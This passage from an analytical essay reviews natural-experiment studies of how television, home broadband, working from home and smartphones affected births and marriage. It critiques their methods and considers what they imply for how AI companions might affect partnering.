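*Television and fertility* (Bönisch and Hyll, 2022) cites research on East German family series in which families had about four children and the mothers had jobs. On West German television, fewer than 8% of female characters had children, and most of the women were young, attractive and unmarried. The East German government tried to stop people watching Western television in the 1960s, but tolerated it from about 1973.

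Bönisch and Hyll compare births from 1962 to 1987 in three East German districts that could not receive Western television and eleven that could. The two groups followed similar trends until 1972. From 1973, fertility in the districts with Western television was on average 5.6% lower than the earlier pattern would predict. East Germany had fairly low fertility, with around 70 births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 over the whole period, so the result extends the evidence beyond high-fertility countries.

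The timing doesn't quite fit the television explanation. The gap was already almost 6% in 1973, yet nearly all of that year's babies were conceived before May, when the East German leader Erich Honecker declared that people could watch what they liked. Unless the rules had relaxed in practice well before then, something else probably contributed. The gap then widened to about 12% in 1977, narrowed to about 3% in 1984 and was back near 6% in 1987, so some of the early shortfall may have come from people postponing births.

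Bönisch and Hyll also use a survey of about 1,500 women from 1988 and 1989. Around Dresden, 70% of the women never watched Western television, while in the other regions 62% watched it daily. Using residence near Dresden as an instrumental variable, they estimate that watching Western television lowered the number of children per woman by 0.13. That is a large difference, since the Dresden women had only about 0.64 children each. But their average age was 23, and women that young can have fewer children because they are starting later. The survey also had only one region without a Western television signal, so anything else unusual about Dresden could affect the result.

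Most of the evidence again points to the content of the programmes. Nearly everyone could watch some television, and women who lived within range of the Western signal but didn't watch it were about as likely to have children as women around Dresden. However, there were few such women, and they had chosen not to watch. People around Dresden also watched less television in total, so Bönisch and Hyll cannot rule out that they spent some of the extra time having sex. They also raise the possibility that Western programmes had no effect and that East German programmes about large families raised births among their viewers, which would still be an effect of content.

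### India, Indonesia and an American reality show

Between 2001 and 2003, the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster surveyed 180 villages in rural India, 21 of which got cable television during the study. As La Ferrara recounts, women in those 21 villages became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife, and they gained more say in household decisions. More children went to school, and fertility fell. Bönisch and Hyll put the fall in the likelihood of pregnancy at 3.7% over about three years. The changes in attitude suggest that the content of the programmes affected fertility, although three years is too short to tell whether women had fewer children or only waited longer between them.

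*The Impact of the Expansion of Commercial Television Coverage on Fertility*, by Dewi, Suryadarma and Suryahadi, compares changes in Indonesian districts as commercial channels expanded. It estimates that increasing coverage from 78% of the population to all of it lowers the crude birth rate (births per 1,000 people) by 6.2%, from 15.39 to 14.44. In a country of 200 million, that would mean about 190,000 fewer births a year. Use of modern contraceptives also rose, which suggests that people were deliberately avoiding pregnancy rather than simply having less time for sex because of television.

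The Indonesian estimate is surprisingly large. If 22 percentage points of extra coverage lower births by 6.2%, going from none to full coverage would lower them by about 28% at the same rate, more than five times the Brazilian effect. The last people to get a signal may have responded unusually strongly, or their districts may have been changing in other ways.

The clearest American case is *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality show that followed teenage girls through pregnancy and its difficulties. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine compared areas where MTV had been more and less popular before the show began, and found that the show lowered teenage births by 4.3% within about two years. Google searches and tweets about birth control also increased. The show made early motherhood look hard, and probably few of the births it prevented would have been planned.

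### Sex and social life

The evidence for the time-use explanation is weaker, at least for births. The largest study, by Lucas and Wilson, uses surveys of nearly 4 million people in 80 low- and middle-income countries between 1986 and 2016. About half the households had a television, and 30% of people had had sex in the past week. People with a television were 1.7 percentage points, or about 6%, less likely to have had sex that week, after controls for age, marriage, schooling, urban residence, other possessions and knowledge of contraception.

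This is a correlation, and Lucas and Wilson treat 6% as an upper limit on the causal effect because people who want less sex may be more likely to buy a television. Two of their other results suggest that even this limit is too high. Women in homes with a refrigerator were 1.2 percentage points less likely to have had sex in the past week, though a refrigerator is unlikely to displace sex. Among men, the researchers found no association with television once they added the full set of controls. If couples were watching television instead of having sex, the men should have reported less sex too.

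The same data also suggest that television's content may affect how many children people want. The ideal number of children was 0.18 lower among women with a television than among women without one, and 0.34 lower among men with one. Couples who want fewer children may have less sex, so even the best-known evidence that television takes time away from sex could partly reflect a wish for fewer children.

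A 6% fall in sex would have little effect on couples who want a baby. Suppose a couple have a 20% chance of conceiving each month, and that chance is proportional to how often they have sex. The chance would drop to 18.8%, and the average wait would rise from 5 months to 5.3, or by about ten days. Unplanned pregnancies could fall by up to 6%, which matters more where few people use contraception.

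Power cuts offer a rough test of whether losing television raises births. Lucas and Wilson cite a study of a long power cut in Zanzibar, after which births rose for a short time. The power cut also put out the lights and stopped many people from working, so the loss of television may explain little of the rise.

Better evidence that television displaces time comes from a study of social groups in Indonesia. The economist Benjamin Olken compared villages that could receive different numbers of channels because of the surrounding hills and valleys. According to La Ferrara's review, villages with more channels had fewer social groups, and people took part in them less. Groups such as savings clubs declined, but religious groups did not. People can meet partners through such groups, but the study did not measure whether fewer people did.

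### Marriage and divorce

Most of this research concerns how many children women had, often in places where three or four was normal. When a Brazilian mother stops at three children instead of four, the birth rate falls because a couple has fewer children, but AI companions would mainly affect whether people have partners at all. The few television studies that cover marriage and divorce are therefore more relevant than their number suggests.

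*Television and family demography* (Hartmann, 2024) uses the same gap in Western reception in East Germany. It finds, using a household survey, that exposure to Western television made people less likely to marry and have children and more likely to divorce. County records support this. Surveys from the late 1980s suggest that the main reason was a change in attitudes to relationships and family life, particularly among women. La Ferrara reports that divorce and separation also increased in Brazil where Globo's signal arrived.

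Bönisch and Hyll's survey fits this only in part. It shows no difference in marriage between women who watched Western television because they could receive it and women who didn't, but the first group were 9 percentage points less likely to live with a partner. Bönisch and Hyll assumed that television should not affect partnership, so they treated the gap as a possible flaw in the comparison. If Hartmann is right, television may have caused the gap, in which case the estimate of 0.13 fewer children leaves out births lost because fewer couples formed. But the same check also showed a difference in religious belief, so the regions may have differed to begin with.

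The German evidence makes it plausible that media can influence whether people form couples and stay together, even in a country with fairly low fertility. Hartmann's explanation is that viewers saw attractive single women on screen and came to think differently about marriage. The evidence doesn't show that people stayed single because television kept them company.

### What each mechanism would mean for AI companions

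If companions influenced people mainly through content, the hours people spent with them would matter less than what they took from the conversations. Someone might come to expect a partner who is always patient, or start to see life without children as normal. But the 60 to 80 million viewers of a typical novela all saw the same small families. A companion app produces a different conversation for each user, so its influence could vary just as much. A user whose companion keeps encouraging him to ask a colleague out may become more interested in dating. Companies could also change the content for everyone with an update, so an effect measured one year might not hold the next.

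If AI companions affected dating mainly by taking up time, the effect would depend on what they replaced. Suppose one evening out in 200 leads to a lasting relationship, and a man spends 100 evenings a year with a companion. If he would have gone out on all of them, he loses an average of half a relationship a year. If he would have spent 90 of them watching television or playing games and gone out on the other 10, he loses an average of a twentieth of a relationship a year.

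Selection is also likely to be a bigger problem in studies of companions than in studies of television. DellaVigna and La Ferrara assume that people choose what to watch for entertainment, without considering how it might affect the outcome under study. That assumption underlies much of the television research, and it is reasonable for Brazilian soap operas, since few people would watch one in order to have fewer children. It doesn't hold for companions, because a man who downloads an AI girlfriend may already have given up on dating.

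## Home broadband

The best-known studies of home broadband find more births among a large group of German women and more marriages among young Americans, but fewer births among American teenagers. If screen time alone reduced births and marriages, broadband should have reduced both, because it brought far more entertainment into the home than television had, along with email, chat and paid work.

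### Births in Germany

Almost all German broadband in the 2000s was DSL, which sends data over copper telephone wires. If a home was more than about 4.2 kilometres from its telephone exchange, part of the copper needed replacing with fibre, which made a connection much more expensive. The exchanges dated from the 1960s, when the length of the wire made no difference to the quality of a call. Households on either side of the limit therefore had equally good telephone service but different chances of getting broadband.

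*Does broadband Internet affect fertility?* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2019) used this limit as an instrumental variable. Its data came from a German household survey covering 17,467 people aged 17 to 45 between 2008 and 2012. Living beyond the limit lowered the chance of having DSL by about 12 percentage points. The paper also used a planning mistake in East Germany, where some areas received an advanced telephone system after reunification that later proved incompatible with DSL.

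Among highly educated women aged 25 to 45, DSL raised the probability of having a baby in a given year by an estimated 13.3 percentage points. The average probability in this group was 7.2%. The extra births were mainly of second or later children and mostly to women in their thirties. Billari and colleagues found no significant effect among less educated women or among people under 25. Their "highly educated" group includes everyone with at least an intermediate school certificate, which is nearly three-quarters of the women aged 25 to 45 in the sample.

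The direction of this result is more believable than its size. An extra 13.3 points every year from age 25 to 45 would give each woman nearly three more children. The margin of error runs from about 1 to 25 points, and the estimate applies only to women whose access depended on their distance from the exchange. Some of these women may also have had a planned child sooner. Billari and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect.

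Their check with county data has the same problem. A typical difference between counties in DSL availability (one standard deviation) raises the total fertility rate by 23% when they use the telephone network as an instrument, and by about 5% when they don't. If the larger figure were right, the spread of DSL should have produced an obvious baby boom. But Germany's rate stayed around 1.35 for several years, as Billari and colleagues note in a summary of their work, *Does broadband Internet affect fertility in Germany?*

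The estimate for less educated women, a fall of 7.4 points, is also very imprecise. Its margin of error is about 24 points either way, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction. The difference between the two education groups could also be due to chance.

Billari and colleagues think broadband made it easier to combine a job with children. Among the highly educated women, DSL raised the share who did some work from home by 29 percentage points and cut working time by about 13 hours a week, mainly because more women worked part-time. Their childcare time rose by 3.7 hours per weekday. The extra births could have caused some of these changes, because a woman with a new baby usually spends more time on childcare and less at work. Billari and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the 2017 draft of the study.

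The other explanations, that broadband gave people better access to information or helped them find partners, have less support. Dial-up was good enough for looking up information about pregnancy or contraception, but people with dial-up were no more or less likely to have a baby. DSL had no significant effect on marriage, and most women having a second child already have a partner. The German result is therefore mainly evidence about births among existing couples.

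### Working from home since the pandemic

The pandemic made working from home far more common, which provides a newer test of the same mechanism. An earlier version of *Work from Home and Fertility* estimated that women have 0.32 more children over their lifetimes when both partners work from home at least one day a week than when neither does. This could be because people who want a large family look for jobs they can do at home.

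*Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by measuring how widely home working became available in each woman's occupation and state. The economist Emily Oster explains that this comparison depends less on which individuals choose to work from home. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of job advertisements offering home working was associated with a 4.5% rise in births over a year. If the relationship is causal, the lasting increase in home working led to about 68,000 extra American births in 2024, just under 2% of the total.

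Davis and colleagues also asked women aged 20 to 39 how a lasting change in whether they could work from home would affect the number of children they planned to have. Gaining the option raised the number by 0.15, and losing it lowered the number by 0.10. Plans are weaker evidence than births, but these answers are consistent with the other results.

Births during the pandemic itself are harder to interpret. Reason's *Research Suggests People Who Work From Home Are Having More Babies* reports that the American fertility rate rose by 1% in 2021, with the largest increase among college-educated women, who could more often work from home. This may partly have been a rebound from a steep drop in 2020. Reason also reports a Norwegian study that found a persistent 10% increase in births. Home working is only one possible explanation for either increase, because the pandemic changed so much else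 about daily life.

### Marriage in the United States

The effect of broadband on marriage is more relevant to the question of AI companions than its effect on second children. *The impact of Internet diffusion on marriage rates* (Bellou, 2015) compared American states where home broadband spread at different speeds. The average state had 0.9 residential broadband lines per 100 people in 2000 and about 14 in 2005. The study measured the share of white Americans aged 21 to 30 who had ever married, using 1990 to 1995 as a baseline because almost nobody had broadband at home then.

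Each extra broadband line per 100 people raised the share who had ever married by 0.52 percentage points. The estimate rose to 1.3 points when Bellou used telephone ownership in 1955 as an instrument, reasoning that states that adopted telephones early would do the same with broadband. She found similar effects among black Americans but no significant effect among Hispanics.

The finding is more credible because the spread of broadband after 2000 was unrelated to marriage in the same states between 1985 and 1990, so the states where broadband later grew fastest did not already have different marriage trends in the 1980s. But the estimates would be too high if marriage held up better after 2000 for other reasons in states like New Jersey, which led the country in telephones in 1955 and was among the faster adopters of broadband. Bellou does control for income, education and several other differences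 between states.

The estimates seem too high. With 14 broadband lines per 100 people, they imply that broadband raised the share of people who had ever married by 7 to 18 percentage points. That share fell from 55% in 1990 to 41% in 2006, so the higher estimate implies that it would have fallen to 23% without broadband. The same calculation gives an impossible result for people aged 16 to 20: an increase of at least 7 points, when only 6.5% of that age group had ever married in 1990. Broadband may well have slowed the decline in marriage, but probably by much less than these estimates imply.

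Broadband may also have affected when people married more than whether they did. Bellou found no effect at ages 31 to 35, and she notes that the long decline in marriage among people in their twenties came mostly from people marrying later. If broadband helped people find a partner sooner, more would be married by 30 even if the same number eventually married.

Search theory doesn't settle whether broadband should raise or lower the chance of a match, because people who meet more candidates also have more reason to wait for a better one, which raises their reservation value. In the earlier example, someone who met one willing candidate a year and accepted anyone above 60 had a 40% chance of a match within a year. If broadband doubles the number of willing candidates to two a year, the reservation value rises to about 69 and the chance of a match to about 52%. If the reservation value stayed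 at 60, the chance would be 64%. With a different distribution of candidates' quality, greater choosiness could outweigh the extra meetings.

Bellou also found evidence that broadband displaced socialising. Using time diaries from single people aged 21 to 30, she estimated that each extra broadband line per 100 people was associated with at least 10 fewer minutes a day of socialising, from an average of 110, and nearly 2 more minutes alone at a computer. The sample was small, and the first figure is implausibly large, since 14 extra lines per 100 people would reduce socialising to zero. If the direction is right, though, young people spent less time with others while more of them married. They may have used dating sites or chat rooms to find a suitable person with fewer evenings out. Evidence that users of AI companions socialise less would therefore not be enough to show that they will marry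 less.

### Births to American teenagers

*Offline effects of online connecting* (Guldi and Herbst, 2016) compared birth rates among girls aged 15 to 19 as broadband spread across American counties between 1999 and 2007. It measured coverage as the share of each county's population living in postal areas with at least one broadband customer. Going from no coverage to full coverage lowered teenage births by about 2.2 per 1,000 girls a year, from an average of 47. Broadband coverage was not significantly related to teenage births three or four years earlier, which makes it less likely that the result reflects an existing trend.

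Coverage was already 75% in 1999, so the effect over the period was much smaller than 2.2 births per 1,000. Coverage rose by about 23 more points, which would have lowered the rate by roughly 0.5 births per 1,000, or about a tenth of the actual fall. Guldi and Herbst calculate the share differently and put it at 7% or more.

The evidence isn't especially strong. When Guldi and Herbst measure the change in births as a percentage, the effect is no longer statistically significant. Their measure of coverage is also crude, because it counts a whole postal area as covered if the area had even one business customer. In 2000, only 3% of adults had broadband at home.

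Teenagers may have used the internet to learn about contraception and the costs of raising a child, or spent time online that they would otherwise have spent with a boyfriend or girlfriend. Guldi and Herbst found no clear change in abortions. Gonorrhoea rates seemed to fall, which would fit either less sex or more condom use, but the estimate was too imprecise to confirm the fall. The 2017 draft of the German study reported a negative but imprecise effect on births among women under 25 and suggested better information as the reason. In the published version, that effect was almost exactly zero.

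A fall in teenage births is poor evidence that fewer people are forming families. Most American teenagers who give birth are unmarried, and many did not plan the pregnancy. A girl who avoids a pregnancy at 17 because she read about contraception hasn't given up on having a partner or children, and she may eventually have as many children as she would have otherwise. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Kids Are Online—and Alright* treats the decline as a success and argues that the $250 million the government spent on abstinence-only sex education between 2010 and 2014 might have been better spent on broadband.

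The effect on total fertility is also tiny. Even the full reduction of 2.2 births per 1,000, at each of five years of age, would lower the total fertility rate by 0.011 children per woman. If Bellou is right that broadband helped people in their twenties to marry, it did so in the same years that it reduced teenage births.

### Why the effects differ between groups

Broadband could have these different effects because people's reasons for not having a child vary with their stage of life. A teenager usually wants to avoid pregnancy, so better information lowers births. A single person of 27 may want a family but have no partner, so a wider search for one can help. A married mother of 35 may want a second child but be unable to fit one around her job, and working from home could make that possible.

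Home entertainment works in the opposite direction if it makes single life more attractive. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* proposes better leisure technology as a cause of falling marriage and births in Japan. Only 2.4% of Japanese births in 2020 were outside marriage, the lowest share in the OECD, so anything that keeps people single there is likely to lower births too. However, the paper relies on a model fitted to Japanese trends rather than a natural experiment.

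The American studies may have missed much of this effect because they cover a period when connections as slow as 200 kilobits per second officially counted as broadband. That speed was enough for writing to a stranger but far too slow for streaming good video. As connections improved, entertainment may have become a larger part of the total effect. Some estimates for later years, mostly about smartphones, are less favourable to births.

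The benefits were also uneven. Accountants and bus drivers could both use broadband to watch films, but only the accountants could also use it to work at home. Billari and colleagues warn of a "digital divide" in fertility, in which educated people come closer to having the number of children they want while others gain nothing. Their data are too imprecise to establish such a divide, but it is reasonable to expect one if broadband raises births mainly by making jobs more flexible.

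Komatsu's *Internet Use and Fertility Intention in China* points out that internet use could make people want more children by raising incomes and making work easier to combine with family life. It could also make them want fewer by spreading new ideas about family size and making time away from work more costly.

Broadband can change where people live. Ma and Mu (2025), in *Digital Roots or Digital Routes?*, studied a Chinese programme that began improving rural internet access in 2015. Better access increased migration from the countryside to cities by 3.2 to 3.4 percentage points, from a starting level of 18.3%. They did not study births, which migration could plausibly raise or lower. It might separate a couple, or take a young man from a village with few single women to a city with many.

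### Separating companions from the rest of AI

AI will also affect births in ways unrelated to romance. It may change people's jobs and how much they can work from home, and a teenager can ask a chatbot about contraception. Suppose that in a country with 100,000 births a year, AI tools that make work more flexible add 2,000 births, better advice on contraception prevents 500, and AI companions prevent 1,000 by keeping people single. Births would rise by 500, and someone looking only at the total might conclude that companions had not reduced births. Without the more flexible work, births would fall by 1,500, and the same person might blame companions for the whole decline.

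Even a good natural experiment might not solve this problem. If researchers compared regions that got access to AI at different times, they would measure the combined effect of everything people did with it. To isolate the effect of companions, they would need an event that changed access to companions but not to other AI tools.

Without such an event, researchers could look for some clues in the pattern of births. If AI companions were keeping people single, the first signs should be fewer new couples and first births, mainly among people in their twenties and early thirties. A change in second births among couples who already live together would more likely come from work, housing or childcare.

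## Smartphones and the fall in births after 2007

Smartphones spread at about the time that births began to fall across much of the rich world. In *Wide and Shallow*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo make the most ambitious case that phones led fewer people to form couples. They argue that phones made shallow contact with many people so easy that people put less time into the few close relationships that lead to marriage and children. They support this with a mathematical model, time-use diaries and comparisons of American counties.

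### A model of closeness

In the model, people divide the time left over from work between building close relationships and everything else, such as watching television or messaging acquaintances. Closeness is like a bank balance that shrinks every year unless someone pays in:

*Dₜ = (1 − δ) · Dₜ₋₁ + hₜ*

Here *Dₜ* is a person's stock of closeness in year *t*, *hₜ* is the share of free time they spend on close relationships that year, and *δ* is the fraction of closeness lost each year. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo set *δ* at 0.15, based on research into how fast friendships and marriages weaken when people neglect them. At that rate, someone who stopped spending time on close relationships would lose half their closeness in a little over four years.

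The chance of a birth rises with closeness:

*b(D) = 1 − e^(−D/κ)*

In this formula, *b* is the probability of a birth in a given year, *e* is about 2.718, and *κ*, set at 10, controls how quickly extra closeness stops making a difference. In the fitted model, average closeness falls from 4.06 in 2007 to 3.18 in 2024, which lowers *b* from about 33% to 27%. The real birth rate is only about 5% a year, so Hudson and Moscoso Boedo multiply *b* by a constant to turn it into the number of children living with the average adult.

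A good phone makes an hour alone more enjoyable, so spending that hour with a friend or partner means giving up more. The model measures the quality of the available alternatives by dividing wages by the price of phones, adjusted for improvements, so a phone that is twice as good for the same money counts as half the price. With this adjustment, the real price of phones fell by 98.6% between 2003 and 2024. In the model, people's desire for children stays the same while the alternatives keep improving.

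The model also allows a phone to become more useful as more of its owner's friends get one. This network effect adds less than 2% to phone quality by 2024, and the results are the same without it.

### What the 43% means

The number of children living with the average American adult aged 25 to 44 fell from 1.31 in 2007 to 1.06 in 2024, and the fitted model reproduces nearly all of that fall. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo then reran the model with phone prices, relative to wages, held at their 2007 level. In that run the number fell only to 1.17, so they attribute 43% of the decline to phones getting cheaper after 2007.

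The other 57% of the modelled decline comes from phones getting cheaper before 2007, which had already reduced the time people put into relationships and kept reducing their closeness afterwards. The model doesn't include housing, jobs or other causes. In the model, the share of free time spent on television, games and computers doubles from about 25% in 1997 to 49% in 2007, then rises only to 53% by 2024. The doubling is hard to believe, because nearly every American home had a television long before 1997. American fertility also rose slightly in the five years before 2007. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo say they don't claim to explain the earlier trend, but more than half of their modelled decline depends on it.

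The close fit is weak evidence too. The model's five parameters were chosen to match six numbers: the share of time spent on screens in four different years, and the number of children in 2007 and 2024. The constant that converts *b* into children was also fitted. The model was therefore fitted to both the start and the end of the fall in children, and phone prices were the main thing in it that could produce that fall. Many other influences that grew steadily over the same years could probably have been made to fit as well.

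Data that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo did not use to fit the model provide a better test. For the OECD as a whole, the model predicts a 17.3% fall in fertility between 2007 and 2019, but the actual fall was 10.8%. Its predictions are closer for 2007 to 2023, with a median fall of 17.8% across member countries, compared with an actual 18.7%. But the model uses the same phone prices for every country, and differences in wages change its predictions by only one or two percentage points, so it predicts similar falls everywhere. Actual changes ranged from a 43% fall in South Korea to a 17% rise in Hungary and Slovakia, where people also bought smartphones.

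The model includes little about partnering, even though the theory is about it. People in the model don't search for a partner or need another person's agreement. Nearly all the modelled decline in births occurs because people with less closeness are less likely to have a child. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo acknowledge that the model captures only a fraction of the changes in marriage and divorce.

The same feature makes the model compatible with countries where births fell mainly within couples, since less closeness could mean fewer couples in one country and fewer children per couple in another. Finland is one such country, and in South Korea childlessness within marriage has also become more important among recent generations. But the model doesn't explain why these two countries differ from the United States, or why Finns with too little closeness to have a first child were still moving in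 together at almost the old rate.

### Less socialising, more screens

The time-use evidence is simpler and more convincing. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use about 253,000 diaries from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey in which people record how they spent a day. Between 2003 and 2024, time spent socialising in person fell from 41 to 32 minutes a day among people aged 15 and over, while time spent on games and leisure computer use rose from 18 to 34 minutes.

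Time use changed more among younger people. At ages 15 to 24, socialising fell from 53 to 35 minutes and digital leisure rose from 36 to 67. The drop in socialising can account for at most 18 of the 31 extra minutes of digital leisure. At ages 25 to 34, when many people form couples, digital leisure rose from 16 to 50 minutes.

These figures make it plausible that screens displaced socialising, but national trends can't show how much of the fall was due to screens. Socialising is also an unreliable proxy for partnering. In Bellou's study, young single people seemed to socialise less as home broadband spread, yet more young people married.

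### Hills, 4G and teenage births

In *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) use terrain as an instrument for fast mobile internet to look for a causal effect on births among girls aged 15 to 19 in 3,084 US counties. They estimate that an extra 10 percentage points of 4G coverage made the decline in teenage births between 2003 and 2018 about 9.8 percentage points larger. They also found that mobile coverage affected conceptions among under-18s in England and Wales, where contraception is free and American changes in welfare and health insurance can't explain the result.

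This assumes that terrain affects births only through 4G coverage, but rugged counties are also poorer, and controlling for income shrinks the estimated effect of 4G by about 65%. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo leave income out because poor coverage may itself reduce income, so controlling for it could hide part of the effect of 4G. That concern is reasonable, but hills also made farming, transport and industry harder long before mobile phones. If the resulting poverty affects teenage births, leaving income out makes the effect of 4G look larger or smaller than it is.

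*A Slippery Slope*, a review of studies that use terrain as an instrument, concludes that violations of this assumption are likely because terrain affects so much of social and economic life. Gallen and Raymond (2021) add in *Broken Instruments* that an instrument becomes less credible as researchers use it to study more causes. The teenage study uses terrain as an instrument for 4G and, separately, for home broadband. The assumption can't hold for both, because it would require terrain to affect births only through 4G in one case and only through broadband in the other. If the problem of income can be set aside, the results are better read as effects of digital infrastructure in general.

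### Could 4G have cut marriage by 34 points?

The estimate for marriage bears more directly on partnering. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo compare American women born between 1985 and 1995. The oldest had turned 25 by the time 4G arrived, while the youngest could use it for most of the years from 18 to 25. They check whether the change in marriage from the older to the younger women differed in rugged and flat counties. This comparison removes permanent differences between counties, so poverty would distort the result only if its effect on marriage changed over those years.

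One estimate is that going from no 4G coverage to full coverage between ages 18 and 25 lowers the share of women who have ever married by 34 percentage points. The estimate stays between 28 and 36 points after controlling for opioid prescriptions or leaving out the worst-affected areas.

Marriage actually fell by less than 34 points. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo put the share ever married at about 56% for women born in 1985 and 35% for those born in 1995, a drop of 21 points. They assume that 4G coverage differed by 50 percentage points between the two groups, so 4G would explain 17 of the 21 points, or about 81%. But elsewhere in the paper, average coverage rises from zero for the 1985 group to 93% for the 1995 group. With that difference, 4G would have lowered the share by 32 points. Without 4G, the share would then have risen from 56% to 67%, even though early marriage had already been declining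 for decades.

Even a correct estimate would not separate delayed marriages from those that will never happen, since women born in 1995 only turned 30 in 2025. It would also leave out unmarried couples who live together.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo support the 4G result with a second estimate, based on home broadband and women born from 1965 to 1995. It gives almost the same answer, a fall of 0.337, but the two estimates can't confirm each other because they rest on opposite patterns in marriage. Each estimate divides the relationship between terrain and marriage by the relationship between terrain and coverage. Ruggedness goes with less 4G coverage, so the negative 4G result implies that marriage held up better among younger women in rugged counties. For the younger women in the broadband estimate, ruggedness goes with *more* coverage, so the same negative result implies that marriage fell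 further in those counties. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo accept that the broadband estimate mixes the effect of technology with other rural changes, and they treat the 4G estimate as the cleaner one.

The precision of the 4G estimate is also unclear. The data cover thousands of counties but only eleven birth years, and the spread of 4G over time affected all counties at once. A test that treats the birth years as the independent pieces of evidence finds no effect distinguishable from zero. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo respond with 500 simulations in which terrain is a valid instrument by design, and all 500 fail a related test of the instrument's strength. Failing therefore doesn't prove their estimate wrong, but the simulations can't show that terrain is valid because they assume it. When they control for both education and poverty, the estimate falls to 0.30 and is no longer statistically significant.

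Fast mobile internet may well have delayed some marriages, but these results are a poor basis for saying how many.

### Does the timing fit?

A simpler argument, and the one that reached most people, is that births fell in one country after another soon after smartphones arrived there. John Burn-Murdoch made this case in the Financial Times in May 2026. The Institute for Family Studies' *Could smartphones be to blame for falling birth rates?* (2026) summarises his article, which notes that births are now falling quickly in poorer countries as well as rich ones.

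Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's study of teenage births has the most systematic evidence on timing. They date the arrival of smartphones in each of 128 countries by the iPhone's release there or by the year when mobile subscriptions reached 80 per 100 people, whichever came later. In 19 rich countries, the teenage birth rate was almost flat in 2007 but was falling by 5.7% a year by 2010. All 19 got the iPhone within about a year of each other, during a financial crisis, so the fall could have had another cause. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo point out that Australia had the same break in teenage births without a recession. The mostly poorer countries dated by their mobile subscriptions are a better test of timing, because smartphones arrived there in different years. The change in those countries was only about a quarter as large as in the rich ones.

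The later timing also fits the smartphone explanation poorly. Median fertility in OECD countries was about 9% below its 2007 level in 2019 and about 19% below it in 2023, so roughly half the decline came after 2019. By then most adults in rich countries had owned a smartphone for years. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo suggest that apps became more absorbing after phones had spread, and note that Meta's yearly revenue per user rose from about $4 in 2011 to $45 in 2023. More absorbing apps could help explain the delay, but they are a different cause from the falling phone prices in the model.

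Cohen and Tennant (2026), in *Are smartphones really to blame for declining birth rates?*, object that Burn-Murdoch's chart removes each country's earlier trend, which makes a long decline look like a sudden drop. Brown (2026), in *The Smartphone Theory of Birth Rate Decline Doesn't Hold Up*, points out that American fertility has been falling since about 1800 and that places with early 4G were probably more urban and liberal. She adds that people may be marrying less because they want fewer children, rather than the other way round. But a new cause could still have sped up a long decline, and the terrain-based instrument was meant to deal with differences between places, even if it does so imperfectly.

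Brown also quotes the teenage study's statement that women over 25 show no response to smartphones, but this result mostly reflects how it was calculated. The researchers subtract the growth of each country's overall birth rate from the growth at each age. Women over 25 have most of the babies in rich countries, so their result there will be close to zero whatever happens to births overall. The study shows that teenage births fell unusually fast, but phones may also have affected births among older women.

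### The iPhone and AT&T

From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network, which created a natural experiment. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) compare 914 counties where AT&T's mobile internet reached over 90% of people with 1,399 where it reached under 10%. They estimate that access to the iPhone lowered births by 4.5% to 8.0% at ages 15 to 19 and by 3.2% to 6.6% at ages 20 to 24, with smaller effects on older women. They attribute 33% to 52% of the fall in American births between 2007 and 2011 to the iPhone.

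The demographer Jennifer Dowd doubts this in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* (2026). She notes that 66% of people in the well-covered counties lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in the others. The recession may therefore have hit the two groups differently. Myers and Hooper give more weight to control counties that resemble the covered ones, but in one of their two methods this leaves the equivalent of only 77 control counties. That method also produces apparent effects in years before the iPhone existed, and in five of six age groups the largest of these is bigger than the estimated effect in 2008.

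Dowd also objects that few people had an iPhone. Only 12% to 13% of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned one in 2011. If ownership was 13% in the covered counties and only owners changed their behaviour, births among owners would have had to fall by 25% to 51% to produce the estimated effect. Ownership was lower in earlier years, which makes the required fall larger. Some effects could have spread to friends and partners who had no iPhone, but early iPhones had few apps and slow connections.

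Myers told CNN that the iPhone was a major factor but not the only one (McPhillips, *Smartphones arrived just before the US fertility rate plunged*). In the same report, the sociologist Sarah Hayford says that young people's better access to long-acting contraceptives is a more direct explanation for the fall in teenage births. A month after Dowd's critique, ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) made the case more strongly, calling the phone the most consequential influence on American births this century. Data from 2007 to 2011 can't support such a broad claim.

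Even if the estimates are right, smartphones didn't lower births mainly by reducing partnering, because Myers and Hooper find similar effects for married and unmarried women. A married woman already has a partner, so a fall in her births has to come from less sex, more contraception or a wish for fewer children.

### Shifting priorities

The main rival explanation is that people's priorities have changed. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) extends Becker's theory of the family to include social norms and the circumstances in which each generation grew up. Parenthood has become less central to adult life because people now have more ways to spend their time and money, and different expectations about work, parenting and the roles of men and women.

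Kearney and Levine follow generations instead of single years. They find that more women in recent generations are childless at every age observed so far, and that completed families are getting smaller. They conclude that short-term changes in incomes or prices can't explain such a broad and lasting shift. In a policy brief, Kearney and Levine (2026) argue that governments may need to go beyond the usual family policies to raise births much.

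The two theories differ most clearly on whether people want children less than they used to. In Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model, the desire for children is constant, but people neglect the relationships that would lead to them. Kearney and Levine think the desire has weakened. Their account fits Finland more easily, because couples who want children less can keep living together without having them. Its weakness is that "shifting priorities" partly restates what needs explaining. Something must have changed priorities in many countries over roughly the same period.

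Phones could be part of the explanation. Myers and Hooper report that Kearney and Levine list the iPhone, email and social media among the possible causes but leave the size of their effects open. Phones might have changed what people see as a normal or attractive life, as Brazilian soap operas seem to have done. If so, they could have lowered births a good deal even if the time people spent on them had little effect.

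### What the model implies for AI companions

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model doesn't include AI companions, so applying it to these products is an inference. If a companion provides company but can't build closeness with another person, the hours spent with it would count in the model as time away from relationships.

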